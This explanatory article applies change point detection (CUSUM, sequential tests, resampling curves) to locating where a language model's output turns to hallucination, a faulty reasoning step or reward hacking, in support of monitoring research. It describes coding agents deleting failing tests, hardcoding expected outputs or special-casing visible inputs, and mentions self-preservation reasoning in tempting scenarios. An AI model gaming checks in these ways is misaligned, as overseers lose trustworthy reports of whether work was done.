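# Change point detection for locating where a language model's computation departs from intended behavior

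## Tokens, reasoning steps and layers as sequences to monitor

Change point detection is the branch of statistics concerned with determining whether and when a sequence of measurements switched from one probability distribution to another. A standard example is the record of the Nile's flow between 1870 and 1970, which settles at a different level after engineers dammed the river. Factories use the same methods to detect when a machine has drifted out of adjustment. The sequence has to stay in the new distribution for a while, so a single strange reading followed by a return to normal does not usually count as a change point.

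A large language model may answer correctly for several paragraphs and then start to invent names, or write half of a program properly and then tamper with the test that checks it. The onset is the first token, reasoning step or layer at which the model departs from intended behavior, though researchers disagree about how to define that departure. Finding the onset statistically requires a numerical score at each position that tends to be higher when the model misbehaves. Scores from intended behavior form the baseline, and the change point is the position at which the distribution of scores changes. The change point can differ from the onset because it is defined by the scores rather than by the model's behavior.

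The theory of fast change detection has long been standard in quality control and finance, but Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, knew of no earlier work connecting it to the detection of invented facts in generated text.

### How a transformer writes

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. English tokens mostly match whole words, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show a German title whose 12 words split into 27 tokens. In their running example, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model on the result. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks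 the end of the response. Earlier tokens are not revised, so an invented date in the third sentence becomes part of the input for the fourth.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it up through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, give the height of the stack as 12 to 96 layers or more. Each layer performs two operations. Attention brings in a weighted mixture of information from the current token and the tokens before it, never from later ones. A small feedforward network then processes each token's vector separately. The layer adds both results to the vector it received, so that if h(ℓ, t) is the vector for token t after layer ℓ, then

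h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ − 1, t) + attention output + feedforward output.

This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, but that does no processing itself. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. After the top layer, a final step converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

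These sequences fit on a grid with tokens along the horizontal axis and layers along the vertical axis. Each cell holds one residual-stream vector, and each column holds the model's computation at one token. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding model with 36 layers that wrote up to 600 tokens per turn, so the grid for a single turn could have up to 21,600 cells.

Information on the grid travels upward and to the right, never to the left. Later tokens therefore cannot alter an earlier column, so a monitor can read each column as it appears, and a researcher can feed a stored response back through the model and recover the same grid. Neighboring cells are far from independent, though much of classical change point theory assumes independent observations. The vector at layer 20 still contains most of what layer 5 added, and each column draws on earlier columns through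 attention.

A reasoning step, usually a sentence or a line, is longer than a token and shorter than the whole response. On the grid, it is a block of adjacent columns. Models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, a practice called chain of thought. Users once had to prompt for these steps, but developers now train models to write them by default, using problems whose answers a program can check.

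### Three ways to go wrong

Most of the test cases involve three kinds of misbehavior. The first is hallucination, which *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) defines as content that sounds plausible but is factually incorrect, such as a made-up citation, a wrong birth year or a court case that never happened. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a student who guesses on a hard exam question. It argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, which would explain why hallucinations persisted even in the best systems of the time.

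A wrong reasoning step is a different sort of failure because its effects appear later in the chain. In one of the textbook's practice problems, Herman feeds birds half a cup of food every morning and every afternoon in December, January and February. The correct chain adds 31, 31 and 28 to get 90 days, notes that two half cups make one cup a day, and arrives at 90 cups. Suppose a model counts only 30 days in January. It gets a total of 89 days, correctly works out one cup a day, and correctly multiplies to get 89 cups. The only mistake is in the first step, although the wrong answer doesn't appear until the end.

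Reward hacking means passing the check without doing the task. Jiang and colleagues describe a coding agent that can pass by repairing the code or by deleting the test that exposes the bug. The agent can also copy the expected outputs into the program or add special cases for the inputs it can see. With any of these hacks, the text may contain no false statements and the program may run without errors.

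In each case, a verdict on the whole response doesn't show where the error occurred. Marking 89 wrong in the bird problem doesn't identify January as the source of the mistake. With reward hacking, the verdict can also mislead, because the agent obtained its passing grade improperly. A single label hardly makes sense for a long factual answer because, as Obeso and colleagues point out, the same paragraph can mix true and false claims. For example, a response may get a historical date right but invent the people involved. Finding the false part requires a score at every position.

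### From a response to a sequence of scores

The cheapest scores come from the model's own token probabilities. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For the four continuations of "So long and thanks for" it is

−(0.44 ln 0.44 + 0.33 ln 0.33 + 0.15 ln 0.15 + 0.08 ln 0.08) ≈ 1.21 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Once the text continues with "all", the textbook's example gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and the entropy falls to about 0.71. A related score, perplexity, depends on the probability of the token that the software actually picked, and it rises when that token was an unlikely one. Both scores are nearly free, but they mix up two kinds of uncertainty. A model that hesitates between "the" and "your" is unsure about wording, and no fact is at stake. Conversely, a model can put high probability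 on a false date.

Text features are a second source. Itkin describes each token by 33 numbers: statistics of the text, the log-probabilities of the tokens, and signals from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one passage follows from another. A trained detector combines these into one score. The approach doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it can work on commercial models available only through an API. However, several features summarize a window of recent tokens, so successive scores are based on overlapping text, which adds to the dependence already present on the grid.

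The third source is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations. In its simplest form, the one Obeso and colleagues use, it computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the vector for one token at one chosen layer, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They place the probe about 95% of the way up the stack. To get training labels, they had a second language model with web search check the names, dates and citations in thousands of responses. Once trained, the probe adds almost no cost, because the model has to compute h anyway in order to write. Jiang and colleagues do much the same for reward hacking, except that they join the vectors from layers 18 and 24 before computing each token's score.

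A number attached to a token doesn't always describe that token, though. Obeso and colleagues trained on labels marking which tokens belong to a false entity, whereas Jiang and colleagues trained on labels for whole coding attempts. Partway through a turn, the score from Jiang and colleagues therefore forecasts whether the completed attempt will count as a hack, given the evidence so far. A high value at token 200 does not mean that the hack began there.

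Scores can also be misleading on tokens that do not yet assert anything. In "Boston is in the US", nothing is true or false until the final word. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a case study in which existing probes confidently labeled such early tokens true or false. Real signals can also be very brief. Obeso and colleagues note that in "born in 2002", the only wrong token may be the final "02", so they adjusted the training to make one high score inside a false entity enough. This is sensible for catching false entities, but it produces isolated spikes rather than the lasting shift that change point methods look for.

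The same method works across layers, where the scores for one token form the sequence. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) trained probes at every layer of Mistral-7b-Instruct, a small open model, and at token positions from the end of the question to the end of the answer, then measured how well each probe separated correct from incorrect answers. Middle to later layers usually gave the best results, and the signal was concentrated in the tokens that spell out the exact answer. A monitor that reads only one layer, or only the last token of a response, can therefore miss most of the signal. For a reasoning step, researchers can take the average or maximum score over the step's tokens.

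### Why AUC leaves out timing

Most published evidence on these scores is reported as an AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores have an AUC of 0.5.

AUC does not depend on the order of the tokens. Suppose a response has 100 faithful tokens followed by 10 hallucinated ones, and a detector scores every faithful token 0.2. If it scores the first five hallucinated tokens 0.9 and the last five 0.2, its AUC is 0.75. An otherwise identical detector that scores the first five 0.2 and the last five 0.9 has the same AUC, but with an alarm threshold of 0.5 it reacts five tokens later. Itkin criticizes the whole field of token-level hallucination detection for evaluating detectors almost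 exclusively as classifiers, when a reader of streaming text cares about how much false material appears before the alarm.

The choice of item to score can also hide timing. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues report an AUC of 0.87 for their simple probe, compared with 0.71 for an adapted version of semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how far their meanings diverge. The gap is good evidence that the activations carry information that sampling misses. But the items are entities, and each entity takes the highest score among its tokens, so the AUC would be the same whether the probe's score rose at the first token of a name or at the last. Jiang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.997 for a monitor that combines activations with features of the final files. That AUC measures how well the monitor ranks finished attempts at the same programming problem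 against each other, so it would be just as high if the monitor could not locate where in the attempt the shortcut began.

### During the response, after it, and across many responses

An online detector works while the model writes. At token t it has only the scores up to t, and it must either raise an alarm or wait for another token. It can add up weak evidence over several tokens, as the CUSUM procedure does, but this causes a detection delay between the onset and the alarm. If the alarm comes early enough, software can still intervene. Obeso and colleagues show a system that declines to answer when the risk of hallucination looks high.

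An offline method estimates where the onset was from the finished response. It can compare everything before a candidate position with everything after it, so it usually locates the onset more accurately than an online method, but any harm from the response may already have happened. Offline methods are useful for investigating why an agent cheated, for example. Researchers also use stored responses to simulate online monitoring. Jiang and colleagues replay recorded attempts and apply their monitors when only 10% to 90% of the final turn is visible.

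The online restriction applies only to the sequence of tokens. The model computes every layer for a token before it chooses the next one, so all of that token's layers are available together. Finding the layer where something went wrong is therefore in effect an offline problem, even in a monitor that runs live.

Change point methods can also be used to monitor a deployed language model over many queries, with one score for each completed interaction, as Xie (2026) proposes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*. The change might be a rise in the hallucination rate after a software update or a shift in how often the model refuses requests, and the remedy might be an audit or a recalibration. Itkin instead applies onset detection within a single generation. Most of the mathematics is the same, but a single generation provides much less data. A deployed system supplies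 new interactions for as long as it runs, whereas the responses in Itkin's data average about 120 tokens, so a method that needs several hundred observations after the change would never raise an alarm on most of them.

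## What counts as the onset of misbehavior

To measure detection delay, researchers must first define the onset of misbehavior. They use four definitions, and the same response can have a different onset under each.

The annotated onset is the first token or step that a reader marks as wrong. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked mathematicians with doctoral-level training to find the earliest flawed step in model-written solutions. A flaw could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification. This onset depends only on the text, not on what the model would have written next. Experts often disagree about where it is. Three annotators checked each solution, and up to two more did if the first three disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions because no three annotators picked the same step. Among the flawed solutions kept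 from Omni-MATH, a source of Olympiad-level problems, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8%.

The commitment onset is the point where the model settles on a bad course. Researchers can locate it by stopping the response at several checkpoints and checking which answer the model favors at each. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) places it at the first checkpoint where the wrong option leads and stays ahead at every later checkpoint. With five checkpoints per response, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images, had settled on the wrong option by the halfway mark in 33.8% of its errors. This onset can only be confirmed once the response is complete, because the wrong option has to stay ahead until the end. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) instead measures commitment by whether the model's hidden states converge across repeated runs of the same task.

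The resampling onset is the point after which most newly sampled continuations end in misbehavior. A false statement doesn't count as the onset if the model usually goes on to correct it.

The internal onset is the first sign of trouble in the activations, which may come before anything is wrong in the text. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe to predict whether a math solution would end in a wrong answer. From the first reasoning step alone, the probe reached an AUC of 0.79, while a classifier that saw only the words of that step reached 0.59. They conclude that models detect their own errors internally, but a probe could also get this result by recognizing hard questions. Wrong solutions did score higher than right ones to the same problem, but they report that comparison for traces, not for first steps alone. *Operational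 Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also examines whether question difficulty could explain such results. Hidden states early in the reasoning predicted correctness much better than simple surface features did, but across questions, a stronger predictor based on the visible text did about as well. The clearer evidence for an internal signal came from comparing two answers to the same question. A high score at the first step may therefore mean that the model is likely to fail, not that something has already gone wrong.

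### Four onsets in one response

Suppose a school needs 150 pens, and a shop sells them only in boxes of 12 at $7 a box. The school has to buy 13 boxes, so it pays $91. A model answers this problem in seven sentences and gets it wrong. The response and all the measurements below are invented.

| Sentence | Probe score | Leading answer if the model stops here | Continuations that reach $91 |
|---|---|---|---|
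| 1. Each box holds 12 pens and costs $7. | 0.1 | $91 | 82% |
| 2. First, find how many boxes 150 pens fill. | 0.6 | $91 | 79% |
| 3. 150 ÷ 12 = 12.5. | 0.6 | $91 | 76% |
| 4. Now multiply by the price of a box. | 0.7 | $87.50 | 65% |
| 5. 12.5 × $7 = $87.50, so the school pays $87.50. | 0.8 | $87.50 | 58% |
| 6. Check: $87.50 ÷ $7 = 12.5, and 12.5 × 12 = 150. | 0.8 | $87.50 | 9% |
| 7. The check works, so the answer is $87.50. | 0.9 | $87.50 | 1% |

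The probe's score jumps at sentence 2, which contains no false statement but frames the problem as how many boxes the pens fill rather than how many the school must buy. The wrong answer moves ahead of the correct one at sentence 4 and stays ahead, so sentence 4 is the commitment onset. An annotator would mark sentence 5, the first false statement. More than half of the continuations from sentence 5 still recover, many of them by stating that the shop doesn't sell half a box. The share that recover drops sharply at sentence 6, where the model checks its work and confirms the arithmetic but misses the actual mistake.

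An alarm at sentence 5 is three sentences late measured against the internal onset, one sentence late against the commitment onset, and on time against the annotated onset. It counts as a false alarm against the resampling onset because it comes one sentence early.

The gaps can be much wider in real agent runs. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes a 100-step attempt to repair Sphinx, a documentation tool, in which the decisive step was step 6 and the point of no return was step 50. Of four language models used as judges, two placed the mistake at step 85 and two found none. A researcher who treated the judges' labels as correct would count an alarm at step 50 as either 35 steps early or false, depending on the judge.

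### Finding the onset by resampling

To find a resampling onset, a researcher cuts the response after its first sentence and has the model write, say, 100 fresh continuations. The share that reach the right answer is the first point on a curve. Cutting after the second sentence gives the next point, and so on to the end. In symbols, the curve estimates

V(t) = P(right answer | question, sentences 1 to t),

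which *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) calls the continuation value. With 100 continuations, a share near one half has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With 16, the standard error is 12.5 points, so small dips mean little.

The researcher still has to decide what counts as the drop. One option is the steepest fall. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* instead uses the step after which the success rate stays at or below 0.1, a threshold chosen so that one lucky success in 16 tries doesn't make a prefix look recoverable. Both rules give sentence 6 in the pen problem, but they can give sentences far apart when the curve falls gradually.

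Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, had already applied this idea token by token. They took one response from GPT-3.5 and, at each position, tried up to ten tokens that the model gave at least a 5% probability. They sampled 30 continuations from each token and used a second model to extract the final answers. Weighting these answers by their probabilities gave a distribution over answers at each position. They reduced each distribution to a single number, its distance from the distribution at the start, and fitted a Bayesian change point model to the sequence of distances. The change point model splits the sequence into segments, each with its own level and slope. They used it to compare the evidence for at least one change with the evidence for none.

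One of the paper's examples is a question that requires identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until token 34, where the response named Mia Sara, who was born in 1967, and the distribution collapsed onto her. The annotated onset and the resampling onset nearly coincide here, but many responses had no change point. The share with at least one was 63% on a task of joining the last letters of names, 32% on multi-step factual questions, 27% on grade-school math and 0% on coin-flip puzzles, with about 30 questions per task. The method also detects changes for the better, since moving toward the right answer increases the distance from the start too.

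Resampling takes a lot of compute. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens to analyze one response. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) worked with sentences instead. They used ten hard math problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. The responses averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations per sentence still requires more than 14,000 per response.

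Merck (2025), in *Locating Reasoning Errors with Active Sampling*, a workshop poster, took the ten incorrect solutions from that dataset and asked how many of the continuations were really necessary. The method, active Bayesian changepoint detection, assumes that the chance of success drops once, at an unknown sentence τ:

P(right answer | cut at t) = p₁ if t < τ, and p₂ if t ≥ τ.

Before sampling, every sentence is equally likely to be τ. The prior for p₁ is Beta(2, 2), centered on one half, and the prior for p₂ is Beta(1, 19), whose mean of 5% reflects an assumption that recovery after the drop is rare. The algorithm samples one continuation at a time, always from the cut with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about τ, so most samples come from near the suspected drop. About 100 continuations per solution were enough to find reasonable change points, roughly a hundredfold reduction.

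The clearest result came from a problem about counting the digit 4. The detector picked sentence 24, which wrongly states that none of the numbers from 481 to 488 has a 4 in the units place (484 does). But Merck had tuned the detector on this problem, and compares none of the ten detections with human labels. The poster is good evidence that active sampling takes little compute when there is one clear drop, but weak evidence about how often the detector picks the right sentence.

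An earlier shortcut is binary search. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) cuts the solution in the middle and samples a few continuations from that point. If any succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. A 144-sentence response needs about eight cuts, but if one batch of samples is misleading by chance, the search moves to the wrong half and cannot return. Merck's method can return to an earlier cut if later results conflict with it.

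Neither shortcut changes what resampling measures. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) that resampling estimates future success, not whether the current step is correct. When they compared the error locations from resampling with those from a language model judge, the two agreed on only about 40% of their samples. They also used a common rule that accepts a step if any of eight continuations succeeds. In the pen problem, that rule would accept the false statement in sentence 5 about 99.9% of the time. Continuations from sentence 6 succeed only 9% of the time, but the rule would still accept that sentence about 53% of the time because it needs only one success in eight.

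The onset also depends on which model writes the continuations, because a strong model can reach the right answer from a prefix where a weak one can't. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels produced when two models continued the same 1,000 solutions. The labels matched on only 79% of steps, with less agreement on longer solutions. If the aim is to find where a particular model went wrong, that model should write the continuations, with the same settings.

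### Responses without a single onset

All of this is simplest when a response is fine up to one point and bad afterward. Many responses don't have that shape.

If misbehavior means cheating, a response in which an agent considers an exploit and rejects it has no onset. For example, an agent might write "I could delete the failing test, but the user wants the bug fixed" and then repair the code. A probe might react strongly to the first half of that sentence, and continuations from the middle of it might cheat more often than usual, but both signals could be back to normal by the end of the sentence. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues provide some evidence against treating alarming sentences as turning points. They resampled reasoning in scenarios designed to tempt an agent into misconduct, and found that sentences about self-preservation had little causal effect on what followed.

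An error that the model later corrects is harder to classify. In one response that Bogdan and colleagues analyze, the model must count the binary digits of the base-16 number 66666. It first heads toward an answer of 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero, and the share of correct continuations falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12. At sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, the share rises sharply, and the response ends with the correct answer of 19. The response has an annotated onset, but a change point model that allows only one permanent drop can't describe the curve. Forcing the language model to answer right after sentence 13 doesn't reveal the recovery, because it hasn't done the conversion yet and still answers wrongly.

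Such cases are common on hard problems. In Zheng and colleagues' data, 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct final answers contained an error, compared with 3.5% for grade-school problems. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) suggests evaluating only the reasoning that is still active after removing whatever the model has retracted. Under that rule, the digit-counting response would not count as misbehavior, but applying the rule requires a way to tell real retractions from empty ones. *FoE* (2026) finds both real and fake corrections, and *First Try Matters* (2025) finds that models' reflections mostly confirm an earlier answer rather than fix it. In *ARBOR* (2026), the first check after an unsupported deduction caught it only 4.7% of the time in logic-grid puzzles, but 30.8% of the time in planning problems. Waiting to see whether the model corrects itself is therefore more reasonable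 in some tasks than in others.

Conversely, a model can reach the right answer and then lose it. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) took 379 points where a small model already had the correct answer and ran four new continuations from each. All four kept the answer at 348 of the points. Twelve of the points came from responses that had originally ended wrong, and new continuations from those twelve kept the answer 47.9% of the time. Failure was therefore more likely at those points than at the rest, but not yet certain.

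When drift is slow, there may be no single sentence where misbehavior begins. If the success rate falls steadily from 80% to zero over 40 sentences, each sentence lowers it by 2 points. With 100 continuations per cut, the difference between the rates measured at neighboring cuts has a standard error of up to 7 points, so no single drop stands out. Merck's model would still return one sentence. The model from Bigelow and colleagues handles this case better because it can fit a slope. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* distinguishes "cliff" from "erosion" in agent runs. Its Sphinx run, with 44 steps between the decisive step and the point of no return, is an erosion.

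Onset is also hard to define when a run contains several independent errors. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) calls an error decisive if correcting it would turn the failed run into a success, and takes the earliest one when there are several. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses the same idea and states that a decisive step exists only if at least one such correction exists. Suppose an agent misreads a date in step 3 and independently drops a decimal point in step 20, and either mistake alone would ruin the result. Correcting only one of them still leaves a failed run, so by this definition the run has no decisive step, even though an annotator would mark two errors.

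Finally, the model may misbehave from its first token. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) studies a question about getting to a car wash, where the model recommends walking without settling how the car will get there. Depending on the condition, 85% to 100% of responses committed to a wrong answer, even when the model could reason first. A resampling curve for such a question starts near its minimum, so it can't drop much further. Most of the apparent improvement from reasoning in an early run came from responses that hit the token limit before giving an answer. The same error can occur in resampling studies that don't separate unfinished continuations from wrong ones.

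If the whole response is bad, a method that compares its earlier scores with its later ones finds no change. A detector whose baseline comes from other, well-behaved responses can still raise an alarm, but it is then in effect classifying the response rather than locating a change within it. Merck's detector cannot report this case because its prior spreads all the probability over the sentences and leaves none for "no change point", a limitation the poster acknowledges. The detector's test was also easier than general use would be, since the dataset left out problems that the model almost always fails.

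### Committed and persistent failures

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) propose that there are two kinds of failure. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early, while in a persistent failure it never settles and uncertainty accumulates throughout the response. They try to tell the two apart using only token probabilities.

For each response, they computed five measures of uncertainty, including entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens. They took the mean and maximum of each measure over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and over the whole response. For each length, a simple classifier used the ten resulting numbers to predict whether the answer was wrong. They graded the classifier by PR-AUC, which puts more weight than AUC on finding failures without flagging many correct answers. If an opening stretch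 predicts failure better than the whole response does, they call the failures committed and the best-performing length the commitment point. If the whole response predicts failure best, they call the failures persistent.

Of 23 configurations, mostly model-benchmark pairs, 14 came out as committed and nine as persistent. The clearest committed case was Gemma4-31B on coding problems, where the first 256 tokens gave a PR-AUC of 0.43, compared with 0.37 for the full response. For Llama-3.1-8B on competition math, the full response was best, and the first 128 tokens scored about 0.06 lower.

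Of the 23 predictions, 20 held, but this result is weaker than it sounds. All 14 committed configurations showed the predicted gain from stopping early, but a configuration was labeled committed only if it showed a gain. Choosing the best of up to six lengths also inflates the gain. The other six successes came from the nine persistent configurations, and the three misses were within 0.003 of zero. The pooled gain for the committed group was only 0.013, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.020. An early peak also doesn't necessarily mean that the model committed to anything. The signal may be strongest at the start for some other reason, such as the difficulty of the question, and averaging over more tokens can then dilute it.

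The commitment point is also much coarser than a commitment onset. It is one of six preset lengths, and a single value describes all of a model's responses to a benchmark. If it is 256 tokens, a particular response could have gone wrong at token 40 or token 900.

Still, the distinction matters for anyone looking for a single onset. The search makes sense for committed failures, and it should concentrate on the opening of the response, because averaging a score over the full text can hide the evidence. In persistent failures, uncertainty accumulates throughout the response, so a method that must return one position may only mark the point that best divides a gradual rise. A score for the whole response would be more useful in that case. Knowing the model isn't enough to tell which kind of failure to expect, since GPT-OSS-20B's failures were persistent on grade-school math and committed on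 competition math.

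## How evidence accumulates to an alarm, and how long it takes

One high score rarely justifies an alarm, because intended behavior produces high scores too. Statisticians have worked since the 1940s on how to add up weak evidence as it arrives, and they have proved limits on how quickly any detector can react.

### The log-likelihood ratio

Suppose a probe's score exceeds 0.5 on 4% of tokens before the change and 36% of tokens after it (these numbers are invented). A score above 0.5 is then 0.36/0.04 = 9 times as likely after the change as before it, and a score below 0.5 is 0.64/0.96, or two-thirds, as likely. If the scores are independent, the ratios multiply, so two high scores and one low score are together 9 × 9 × 2/3 = 54 times as likely after the change as before it.

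Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. If p₀ is the baseline distribution and p₁ the distribution after the change, the log-likelihood ratio of a score x is

ℓ(x) = ln [p₁(x) / p₀(x)].

In the example, a high score adds 2.20 nats and a low score subtracts 0.41 nats. The three tokens together add ln 54, or 3.99 nats.

After the onset, each token contributes 0.36 × 2.20 − 0.64 × 0.41 ≈ 0.53 nats on average. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p₁ ‖ p₀), a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is the information rate of a detector that adds up exact log-likelihood ratios. On baseline tokens the average is −0.30 nats. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that the average is always negative before the change and positive after it, provided the two distributions differ. A running sum of log-likelihood ratios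 therefore tends to fall while the model behaves as intended and to rise once it doesn't.

When scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the change raises their mean from 0 to μ, a token with score x adds evidence ℓ(x) = μx − μ²/2, and the average evidence per token after the change is D = μ²/2. A shift half as large therefore provides a quarter as much evidence per token on average.

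### Testing a whole response

In the 1940s Abraham Wald worked out how to choose between two explanations while the data are still arriving. Either all the observations come from p₀ or all of them come from p₁. Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds up the log-likelihood ratios and continues for as long as the sum stays between two thresholds. If the sum reaches the upper one, the test decides for p₁, and if it reaches the lower one, for p₀. For a false-alarm probability α and a miss probability β, the thresholds are approximately

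upper = ln[(1 − β)/α], lower = ln[β/(1 − α)].

With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the thresholds are 4.5 and −2.3. In the probe example, three high scores in a row would be enough to flag a response, and six low scores in a row would be enough to clear it. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, with independent observations, no test with error rates as low as this one's needs fewer observations on average, whichever explanation is true (described in Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*).

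*Diverging Towards Hallucination* (Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai, 2025) applies a simplified version to models that answer questions about images. Its method, MTRE, uses the model's output at each of the first ten tokens to estimate the probability p that the response is truthful. It then adds up ln[p/(1 − p)] and accepts the response if the total is zero or more, so positive values here are evidence of truthfulness. MTRE has no second threshold and does not wait for stronger evidence. The sum treats the ten tokens as independent given the truthfulness of the response, an assumption the team makes for tractability.

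The extra tokens help on some tasks. When models had to count overlapping circles, MTRE's average AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.87 for a probe that saw only the first token. On MathVista, a collection of visual math problems, both had an AUC of 0.71 at predicting whether the model's answer was wrong. MTRE can't detect that a response will go wrong at token 40 unless the first ten tokens already contain a sign of it.

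Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, instead test an agent's run after every step. A verifier, such as a second language model, scores the work so far. E-valuator then computes

M_t = P(scores up to step t | the run fails) / P(scores up to step t | the run succeeds).

It estimates this ratio with a separate logistic regression for each step. The ratio covers the whole sequence of scores at once, so the method doesn't have to assume that the scores are independent.

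The threshold comes from Ville's inequality. On a run that will succeed, M_t behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. The chance that the gambler ever reaches $100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the game lasts. An alarm at M_t = 1/α therefore stops at most a share α of successful runs. This guarantee holds only for the exact ratio. When a variant of the rule used estimated ratios, it exceeded its limit on two of the three datasets in the main comparison. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold from the highest values of M_t in past successful runs. With the settings in their experiments, a 1% limit would require at least 765 such runs.

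On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, with a 40% limit on false alarms, E-valuator flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores flagged 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones. On competition math with a 30% limit, E-valuator rejected failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the alternatives took at least 6.8. At one setting, stopping runs early saved 16% of the tokens but reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%. These gains are useful for saving compute, but false-alarm limits of 30% or 40% would be far too loose for a monitor that interrupts users.

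Both methods ask whether the response as a whole is bad, so an alarm from E-valuator at step 6 doesn't place the mistake there.

### Page's CUSUM

A response that starts well and then goes wrong fits neither of Wald's explanations. In the following invented trace, the response starts to go wrong at token 8.

| Token | Log-likelihood ratio | Plain sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
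| 2 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| 6 | −0.7 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| 7 | −0.3 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 8 (onset) | 1.1 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.1 |

Wald's plain sum is at −1.3 when the trouble starts, so the bad tokens first have to offset the −1.3 from the good ones. At token 12 the sum is 3.8, short of an upper threshold of ln 100 ≈ 4.6. A lower threshold of −1 would make the outcome worse, because the test would accept the response as normal at token 4 and stop.

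E. S. Page, who was working on industrial quality control, published a remedy in 1954. If the change happened at token k, only the tokens from k onward are evidence for it. Nobody knows k, so the detector uses whichever value gives the largest sum:

S_t = max over k of [ℓ(x_k) + … + ℓ(x_t)], or 0 if every such sum is negative.

A new token adds the same amount to every candidate sum, so the best candidate stays ahead of the others. The only additional possibility is that its sum turns negative, in which case "no change yet" becomes the better explanation and the total returns to zero. The detector therefore needs to store just one number:

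S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln [p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)]).

This is the CUSUM. In the trace, token 1 would take the sum to −0.6, so it stays at 0. Token 2 raises it to 0.3, and token 3 would take it to −0.2, so it returns to 0. Token 5 raises it to 0.9, but the next two tokens bring it back to 0. Every token from token 8 onward adds evidence, and the sum passes 4.6 at token 12, for a detection delay of four tokens. The last reset, at token 7, is also a clue to where the change began.

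A threshold of 0.8 would have caused a false alarm at token 5, three tokens before anything was wrong. A threshold of 1 would have caused an alarm at token 8, with no delay and no earlier false alarm, but only because this baseline is seven tokens long and happens never to exceed 0.9.

The Shewhart chart, a simpler method from factory quality control, compares each observation separately with a threshold. With a threshold of 4.6, it would raise no alarm in this trace, because no single token contributes more than 1.4 nats. Xie and colleagues note that, for a given rate of false alarms, the chart maximizes the chance of an alarm at the moment of the change. It would therefore suit an error confined to one token, such as the final "02" of a wrong birth year. CUSUM is better when each token provides a little evidence and the misbehavior continues.

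### Average run length and expected delay

To compare detectors fairly, researchers need one number for false alarms and another for speed. If T is the token at which the alarm comes and θ is the onset, the usual choices are

average run length = E[T], when no change ever happens,

expected delay = E[T − θ], given that no alarm came before θ.

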